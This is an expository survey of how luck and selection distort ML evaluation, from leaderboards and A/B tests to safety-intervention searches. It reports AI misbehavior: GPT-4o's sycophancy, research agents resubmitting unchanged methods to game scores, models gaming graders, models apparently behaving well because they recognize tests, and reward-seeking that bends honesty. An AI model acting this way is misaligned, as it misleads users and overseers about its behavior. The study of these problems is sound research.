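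Two experiments trained models to judge other models' work. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a model rewarded only for picking the better of two responses chose as accurately as a model also rewarded for good reasons, but its stated reasons deteriorated into generic claims that one response was more correct. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded for a correct final judgment got better at finding the first wrong step without being rewarded for it. The improvement was smaller and less consistent on records of agents at work than on math. To judge a math answer, a model usually has to check each step, but an agent may fail because it omitted a necessary action, so there is no wrong step to find.

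None of these experiments varied the advantage of sound reasoning while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do so by training on different proportions of digit-cancelling fractions, or by measuring α and β for each question beforehand and checking whether they predict which flaws survive. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies training pressures of this kind, might help.

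### Sixty runs that chose their own rewards

The experiments described so far had correct answers to check against. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes 60 training runs that had none. Each run started from the same model, Qwen3.5-2B, and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts asked about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria, and GRPO used that score as the reward.

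The runs produced models that behaved differently from one another. Before training, the model always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Afterwards, one version called itself Llama-3 and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Some expressed love for the universe, some wrote like party loyalists, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Another had learned to state that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Many claimed to be conscious, although some of those had learned to answer yes to everything.

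Half of the runs used different wording to ask for the reward, but that cannot explain the differences among the 30 runs within each half. Those runs had the same starting model and the same prompts, so the differences must have come from chance, mainly in which answers and ratings the model happened to produce. Self-reward can then amplify an early accident, because each update changes the grader along with the behavior it grades. A trait that reliably earns reward, such as reward-seeking, should instead appear in run after run, though vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no sign that training had produced reward-seeking in the open model Olmo 3.

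Zhong calls the work a toy project, and it doesn't show that luck entrenches mistakes on real tasks. No persona was correct, so none of the runs made a wrong choice. A fixed grader with right answers would also have made the runs converge somewhat. But *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* finds that even on reasoning problems, which have right answers, models that reward their own answers can reinforce mistakes they are confident about.

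### A gamble that looks good only in hindsight

Some credit-assignment methods try to remove luck from the reward itself. A lottery illustrates the problem they address. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket for $1 or decline. One ticket in ten pays $6, so buying loses 40 cents on average. The agent buys a ticket in 100 episodes and declines in 100 others. About ten episodes end in a profit, and the agent bought a ticket in all of them. If a developer trains the next model to imitate only the profitable episodes, it will always buy.

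A policy gradient does better because it also counts the losses. The average result over the 200 episodes is a loss of 20 cents, so the purchases receive a total credit of −20 and the refusals +20, which makes buying less common. But a small batch can still make buying more common. With four purchases and four refusals, there is a 34% chance that at least one ticket wins, and one win is enough to make buying look better than refusing.

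On math problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, imitating successful attempts favors the method that succeeds more often. Imitation fails in the lottery because declining to play never counts as a success, even when it is the sensible choice.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), by Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba, analyzes this failure in models that learn from recorded episodes and then choose actions to match a requested result. If someone requests a $5 profit, such a model buys a ticket, because every episode that made $5 began with a purchase. The paper's solution groups episodes by features that don't depend on chance events and gives each episode its group's average result. Every purchase then has a value of −$0.40 and every refusal has a value of zero, so a model asked for the best available result declines to buy.

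Thomas Mesnard and colleagues had proposed a different method, counterfactual credit assignment, in 2021. It compares the agent's result with what the agent would have earned on average with the same luck. Suppose the agent buys half the time, and everyone learns afterward whether the ticket was a winner. The agent's average profit is $2.50 when the ticket is a winner and −$0.50 when it isn't. A winning purchase earns a credit of 2.50, where the ordinary policy gradient would give 5.20. The average credit for buying is still −0.20, but the variance of the update falls by half, so the algorithm needs half as many episodes for the same precision.

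Hindsight information must not reveal what the agent chose. If the comparison accounted for the agent's own profit, the expected result would equal the actual one, and every choice would get zero credit.

Both methods came from research on games and small simulated worlds, and they don't transfer easily to digit-striking, where the luck is in which question the model gets. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, which cannot remove this luck because every digit-striking attempt at 16/64 succeeds. The algorithm would have to credit each solution method with its average success over many similar questions, which requires recognizing the same method in differently worded solutions.

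### Process rewards, and how models can game them

Process rewards deal with the problem more directly by grading the steps. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a question about two pairs of magnets, even though it had misread two facing south poles in the picture as a north and a south. An outcome reward would have given the solution full credit, but a review step detected the error and gave the solution a negative score.

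A program can grade the steps when they are formal enough. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine from given facts. For each question, the model wrote a case for each of the three answers, with formal proofs for "true" and "false" that the proof checker Lean tested. The final answer still affected the credit for the whole response, but each case also got its own credit, so a valid proof could earn reward even when the final answer was wrong. The full system beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 1.8 to 6.4%, depending on the model. Some of that gain came from letting the trained model use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs.

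Most reasoning has no such checker, so developers use a learned grader, which makes its own mistakes. Training on its process scores selects for whatever the grader overrates. Mang and colleagues found that an existing step-by-step grader was much worse than their rubrics at spotting flawed solutions with right answers. But 17.6% of the solutions to which their rubric model gave full marks were also flawed. Their grader also stayed fixed while the model it graded kept changing, so it could come to undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning.

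Graders can also give high process scores to solutions whose steps look coherent but whose answer is wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and subtracts from each wrong attempt's process score the average for all wrong attempts at the same question. If three wrong attempts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their bonuses become +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. These bonuses sum to zero, so wrong attempts gain no reward as a group, but the better ones still get more credit. The method does not address the opposite case, where a bad solution has the right answer.

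A model rewarded for sufficient reasoning could also raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, since GPT-4o-mini would then not need to see the question separately. To test for this, Yu and colleagues repeated the measurement with every paraphrase of the question removed. The scores still improved, which suggests that the model had learned to do more than repeat the question.

*AudioRSI* (2026) notes that in audio tasks a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful listening, and proposes that the model supply its own process reward by grading its steps. The grader can then improve along with the model. But it may also share the model's mistakes, as in the self-confirming loop, so someone still has to compare its grades with an independent judgment of the steps.

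## What leaderboards and product releases show

Researchers running an experiment can retrain with new seeds and measure the candidates that lost. Companies usually choose once and show the public only the winner. But some records from outside the lab are detailed enough to check, mostly because someone later tested the winners on new data.

### Image benchmarks that survived years of reuse

ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was one of the main tests for object-recognition programs in the 2010s. For almost ten years, researchers compared models on the same test images and often tuned hyperparameters on them, so the winner's curse should have inflated the best scores.

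To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with much smaller training requirements. They drew new photographs from the same sources, copied the original labeling procedure, and tested models from across the decade on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Four of the ImageNet models show the pattern:

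| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Anyone who chose PNASNet for its top score made the wrong choice, but it cost them less than a tenth of a point.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on new images than earlier ones did. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had mostly produced lucky scores. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, a one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

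Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were harder. They built three new ImageNet test sets, which differed in how many paid workers agreed that a photograph showed the labeled object. On the set with the most agreement, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images. On the set that most closely matched the original level of agreement, they scored 11.8 points lower.

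The matching may have introduced a small winner's curse of its own. As few as ten workers judged each photograph, and many photographs in the pool fit their labels poorly, so one that seven in ten workers accepted probably owed some of that approval to luck. The new images could therefore be harder than the old ones even if workers accepted both at the same measured rate.

The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

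### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests and randomly divides each contest's test data into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part decide who wins. The public part thus serves as a selection set and the private part as a held-out set, and the two are normally equally difficult, so scores on them can be compared directly.

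*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of them, the score was the share of correct answers. Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of these, where the organizers hadn't split the data properly. The best 10% of submissions sometimes had inflated public scores, but typically by less than a percentage point.

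The size of the tests explains much of this. In a contest run for the insurer Allstate, contestants made 24,532 submissions, and the public part of the test had 59,657 examples. The leaders reached about 55% accuracy, and at that level a single score has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If every submission had been equally good, with independent errors, the luckiest score would have overstated accuracy by only about 0.8 points. The actual gap among the top 10% was about 1 point, which is still small, though luck alone probably doesn't explain all of it. Most contests with large gaps had poorly split data or very small tests, including one with only 90 public examples.

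Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of selection. Gaps too large to come from a random split were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which the team could not have tuned to the public scores.

Even a small gap can decide a close contest. Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank because noise alone can reorder nearly equal entries. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth, having adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the top public entry averaged third or fourth place on private queries, depending on the measure. But there were only 45 private queries, so its public lead may have been more trustworthy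 than its private rank. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings and therefore uses the private ones.

### Twenty-seven private tries

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

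*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 private variants on the site's leaderboard for models that process images. The researchers disclosed that eight of the thirteen of them worked at Cohere or its research lab, which had its own models in the rankings.

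"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates how much a company gains by publishing only its best score, but it reports conflicting gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. In a small test on Chatbot Arena itself, the same Cohere model was entered twice under different names and received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

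LMArena disputed these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping margins of error. With margins of about 20 points, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, but it does show how easily luck can move a model past several competitors.

The operators also simulated a company submitting 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes for each. The highest rating was about 11 points too high. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, so the highest of 50 identical variants should be about 14 points too high.

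Most of the disagreement comes from what each simulation counts. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that Singh and colleagues did not separate luck from real differences between the variants. If some variants really are better, testing 27 helps the company find a better one, and that part of the gain isn't inflation. Singh and colleagues can still object that a company with 27 tries has an advantage over one with a single try. LMArena replied that any developer may test several variants if the site has room, though Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

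A model variant that voters really prefer isn't necessarily better in general. If voters reliably like its style, its success is closer to an exploit than to a lucky mistake. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model could adapt to the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

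LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, it began marking new models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants at once as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that the site first tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. But under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

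Fresh votes reduce the inflation, but more slowly if the old votes still count. In that case, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 lucky ones would reduce an 11-point inflation only to about 7. If luck led a company to release the wrong variant, correcting its score afterward doesn't replace it with a better one.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

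The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory, newer data and an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but their hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release checks didn't test for it.

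The company weighed the favorable numbers against the testers' unease and released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not working as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

This mistake probably wasn't due to luck. OpenAI hasn't published the A/B results, so a fluke is possible, but users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI says it used such ratings both to train the update and to judge it in the A/B test. The test could therefore reward the behavior that the training had strengthened. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A larger test over the same few days would probably have given the same result, because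 it would have relied on the same kind of feedback.

OpenAI believes that the changes together added to the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately can't detect such an interaction, however many users take part.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates first.

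The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how often such hunches are right. OpenAI hasn't published a count of the updates that felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble. Knowing the outcome also makes the decision look worse, as it did for the students who rated the heart operation. It is easier to criticize OpenAI for not testing for a risk it had already discussed, because that would have been a weakness even if the release had gone well.

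### Adding up the winners at Airbnb

A/B tests can also lead a company to overestimate the combined effect of the changes it launches. Suppose a travel site tests 100 ideas, each of which would raise bookings by 0.1%. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and the site launches an idea if its measured gain exceeds 1.64 standard errors. About 26 ideas pass, and their measured gains add up to about 5.8%, compared with a true total of 2.6%.

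In this example, the total is more than twice the true figure, even though every launch was a good decision. The site's mistake was to reject 74 other good ideas.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a way to estimate the bias in such totals for Airbnb. If an experiment has a true effect a and a standard error σ, and the company launches the change when the measured effect exceeds c, the experiment adds an expected overstatement of

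σ φ((c − a)/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The company adds this up over all its experiments, including those it didn't launch, since each had some chance of passing by luck. In the example, every experiment contributes about 0.032 points, so the total overstatement is 3.2 points.

The company doesn't know the true effects, so it has to use a substitute. If it uses the measured effects, the estimated bias in this example averages about 2.5 points instead of 3.2, which removes most but not all of the overstatement. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a statistician answering a question about Airbnb's method recommends using all the experiments together to estimate how much true effects vary, then shrinking each measured effect as h² shrinks a checkpoint's lead.

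*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users. The overstated totals can also affect later decisions. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) discusses companies that divide resources among product groups by the estimated impact of their launches. If those estimates aren't corrected, a group with lucky results could get more staff and run more of the next experiments.

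### The candidates nobody sees

Airbnb's correction estimates how much the winners' gains were overstated, but it doesn't identify which launches were mistakes. The other public records have similar limits. Recht and colleagues tested published models, not ones that researchers had abandoned. Arena gives private test results to the developer, so outsiders can't check whether one of Meta's other variants would have done better with fresh votes. This gap is large. When LMArena published *Celebrating Community Impact*, it had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models. Kaggle is a rare exception because it scores every submission on the private data.

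Tracing rejected candidates takes a lot of work. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* did so for AppCampus, a Finnish program that funded apps for Windows phones. Research assistants searched app stores, social media and archived web pages to find out whether the developers of rejected proposals had released their apps anyway, and how many people had downloaded them. Funding and training also affected how well the chosen apps did, so the comparison with rejected apps had to adjust for that. Across 3,580 proposals, AppCampus repeatedly funded apps that failed and rejected ones that succeeded. When it gave more weight to applicants' past achievements and added more screening, its evaluators made more errors, because they relied too heavily on earlier success, which owed more to chance than they assumed.

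The cases that become public aren't a random sample. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update because the model's behavior was conspicuous enough to force a rollback. A flaw that slightly lowers the quality of every answer might never attract attention, so no one can tell from public incidents how common lucky mistakes are.

The persistence of a lucky mistake is even harder to observe. Suppose a company picks one of two nearly equal models by luck, then spends a year building tools and training data around it. By then, the chosen model will probably be better than the rejected one, but much of its lead will come from the extra work. Retesting the old rejected model would show whether the original choice was wrong, but not what a year of work on that model would have produced, and no company is likely to repeat the year to find out.

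## How labs choose safety interventions

When the bad behavior is rare, a lab choosing a safety intervention has few bad responses to count. Many of the lab's ideas also probably don't work, so even a good test can pass more useless interventions than useful ones.

### Twenty interventions, two of which work

Suppose a lab tries twenty interventions against deception, and only two work. The lab's test passes 90% of the interventions that work and 20% of those that don't. On average, 1.8 of the two working interventions pass, along with 3.6 of the eighteen useless ones. So only a third of the interventions that pass really work.

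A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning a useless intervention that passed the first test still has only a 20% chance of passing the second.

| | Working | Useless | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty interventions | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Passed the first test | 1.8 | 3.6 | 33% |
| Also passed an independent test | 1.62 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Also passed a test with the same blind spot | 1.8 | 3.6 | 33% |

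In the last row, the useless interventions may have passed because they taught the model to give honest-sounding answers to a questionnaire, without changing what it does elsewhere. If the second test is another questionnaire, they will pass again and the lab will learn nothing. But if the lab assumes that its tests are independent, it will believe that 69% of the interventions that passed both tests work.

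Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the useless interventions that passed the first test were lucky, and the other half exploited a blind spot that both tests share. A second test then raises the share of passing interventions that work to 43%. A third test of the same kind raises it only to 44%, because the second has already removed most of the lucky interventions and those that exploit the blind spot keep passing.

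This mistake could matter a lot if AI agents take over much of the research on making AI safe. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that such a program could produce a catastrophically misleading assessment of the next generation of agents, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. According to the forum version of their argument, errors in separate studies tend to be correlated because the studies share assumptions and methods, research agents share training data and weights, and human researchers share biases. The overall assessment can then be wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound. In the table, too, the lab is right about how accurate each test is, and its only error is to treat the tests as independent.

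### Checking a model or training it to pass

A misalignment detector is a test for whether a model has goals that its developers didn't intend. Developers can use it to check finished models and discard those that fail, or they can reward a model during training for passing it. In his 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argues for checking and calls training against the detector doomed.

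In MacDermott's example, a lab has a list of training ideas, and only one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the lab picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the lab must train between five and six models to get one that passes.

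If the lab trains each model to pass, and a tiny change can get a misaligned model past the detector, training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott compares this to wanting to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and using a translation question to test for it. A stranger who can answer on the spot probably does speak French. But if the question is on a poster down the street, people who don't speak French will look up the answer before they arrive.

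Developers use earlier scores, rather than chance, to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score instead of any passing one. MacDermott accepts that this makes it possible to overfit to the check, but says the problem is much smaller in practice. The ImageNet and Kaggle results support that claim for ordinary benchmarks, though the models in those tests had no reason to hide anything.

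A comment on the essay points out that a lab's ideas may succeed or fail together, which seems a more serious difficulty for a lab with a long list of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is back to 10%. A lab that keeps trying until a model passes will also end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, because some model always passes eventually. When ideas are correlated, a lab needs to know how many failures came before a pass to interpret it.

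Checking also does little when good ideas are very rare and the detector is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes this, and mentions that several decent detectors could together match one excellent detector if they are independent.

Training against a detector may also work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later essay about systems that read a model's written reasoning, argues that training against imperfect measures of good behavior can help produce it. The disagreement is about the easiest way for a particular model to pass the detector. In MacDermott's example, the easiest way is to hide the problem. If fixing the problem is just as easy, training may well do that.

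### Agents that search for safety fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an unusually full record of a search for safety interventions. Through Anthropic's fellowship program, the researchers had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

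Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU and received the model's scores. Agents could read each other's results and extend each other's code. They never saw the test questions and couldn't train on them, but they used the scores to decide what to try next, so the search was itself a form of checking, repeated about 150 times for each failure.

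Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. They calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score about 25%. If a method made no progress on one of the benchmarks, it would score zero, so a single lucky result wasn't enough to win.

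The best score rose over time for all ten failures. By itself, this is weak evidence that the methods improved, since the best of a growing set of noisy scores rises even when nothing improves. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result, and the only one to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

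Each failure had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on all ten, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model. If the winning methods had no real effect, that would happen only about once in a thousand tries. So lucky questions in the original benchmarks can't explain the overall result, though beating an untrained model doesn't show that the winner was the best of the 150.

The held-out benchmarks also differed in how well they could reveal blind spots they shared with the original tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's site, lists a held-out test for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, that used a new setting in which the model used tools. For power seeking, the held-out test used new games from the same collection of text adventures, so a flaw in how that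 collection measures power seeking would affect both the original and held-out tests.

Petri, an auditing tool, provided a more varied check. One model invents a scenario and talks to the target model, and a judge scores the worst thing the target did. Models trained with the agents' methods behaved better than untrained ones on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Chen and colleagues had used held-out scores to choose which leading method to audit, so the held-out benchmark became a second selection set. They didn't use Petri scores to choose anything, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the Petri results.

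Petri's scenarios are new, so they rule out tricks that depend on a benchmark's format. But they are a less independent check on what counts as good behavior, because Claude models proposed the fixes, reviewed the code, invented the scenarios and judged the conversations.

Chen and colleagues also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This required new training runs, so a lucky run on the small model can't explain the gains. They tested the larger models on held-out questions that they had already used to help pick the methods, so some luck could have carried over, but the larger models also did better on Petri.

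The weakest check concerned side effects. The rules disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, grade-school math or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could reliably catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the methods shared a starting model. The fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions. If a lab adopted a series of such fixes and compared each new model with the previous one, its model could lose a lot of ability without ever failing the check.

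The agents' search also showed why a lab needs several measures of the same failure. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. They did not test whether the gains persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a lab would need to know before building on a winning intervention.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Participants had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained it with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. That average includes three failures on which every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's general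 abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

This comparison favors the agents. The people had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. A rough calculation shows how large the bias from picking the best score could be. Suppose a failure has four benchmarks with 200 questions each, and the untrained model gets half of them right. Random variation in the choice of questions then gives each method's score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 9 points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and share their test questions. Retesting the winning method and the best human idea on new questions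 would remove this bias.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that didn't, perhaps because the agents read the same literature in both cases. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. According to the human proposal, choosing the right checkpoint would matter more than any hyperparameter.

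In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. Because this experiment used Petri to choose among the attempts, 65% is probably somewhat too high.

### Training for good character, and a replication

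In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention at OpenAI. They added a small set of realistic conversations to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The conversations covered subjects such as health, law and engineering, and tested traits like honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning, so extra training can't explain the difference between the two models.

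The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating for reward, harmful advice and other problems. One lucky training run could raise many of these scores together, so they aren't independent evidence that the material helped. Two variations of the experiment make luck a less likely explanation. In one, training on health conversations alone improved behavior on unrelated tests, including ones for deception. In the other, training without any health or science conversations still improved the model's answers about health.

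The gains also held when Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted the model to adopt a harmful persona. The model still responded as much as the comparison model to prompts asking for more helpful health answers, so it hadn't become resistant to prompting in general. It was also harder to corrupt by further training on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore explain part of the resistance.

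Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI's data and training environments aren't public. Samyani and Jozdien built an open version in December 2026 (*Beneficial Trait RL*). They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The core results held. The model improved on traits in subjects it hadn't trained on, did better on other alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to harmful personas.

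The effects were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not be good enough to improve these models, and that newer models may have less room to improve. Better conversations should bring the effect back if the data are at fault, but they won't help much if the models have little room to improve. In that second case, the models should also score well before training.

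The method may also happen to suit GPT-OSS-20B for reasons nobody has identified, or the successful run may have been partly lucky. Samyani and Jozdien have published their code, data and trained models, so others can find out by repeating the runs with new seeds. For now, the replication makes it unlikely that OpenAI's result was a fluke, but a lab shouldn't assume the method will work on its own model.

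### Good behavior from a model that recognizes the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves during a test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarizes several assessments in which that assumption was doubtful. Apollo tests whether new models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In its September 2026 assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51% of samples, Astra also said that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days with a near-final version, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

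Chance can't explain such a large drop, and Astra's stated awareness of being tested can't fully explain it either. Suppose Astra never falsified labels when it mentioned a test, and otherwise falsified them as often as Sol. If it mentioned tests as often in this environment as in the samples overall, it would still have falsified labels in 18 to 21% of runs. So either Astra was less inclined to falsify labels, or it often recognized the test without mentioning it.

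A low rate of bad behavior in tests doesn't show whether a model always behaves well or only does so when tested, because the result would be the same either way. It is like a test that passes 90% of working interventions and 90% of useless ones. If two of twenty interventions work, then on average 10% of those that pass will work, the same share as before the test. Running the test on a thousand more cases wouldn't change that.

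Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and found much less misbehavior than in earlier models. But the model also said significantly more often that it was being evaluated. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the evaluators who would be reading its reasoning. As with Astra, the increase in voiced awareness lowered Apollo's confidence.

### A habit that earns reward reliably

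A model may also behave well because it is reward-seeking, meaning that it aims for the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to measure this. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

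The measure, called the grader gap, is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Reading a lot about list comprehensions might make any model use them more, but that would affect both copies and cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, but it stayed close to zero when the documents set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. It could then either break the promise or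 admit that it couldn't finish.

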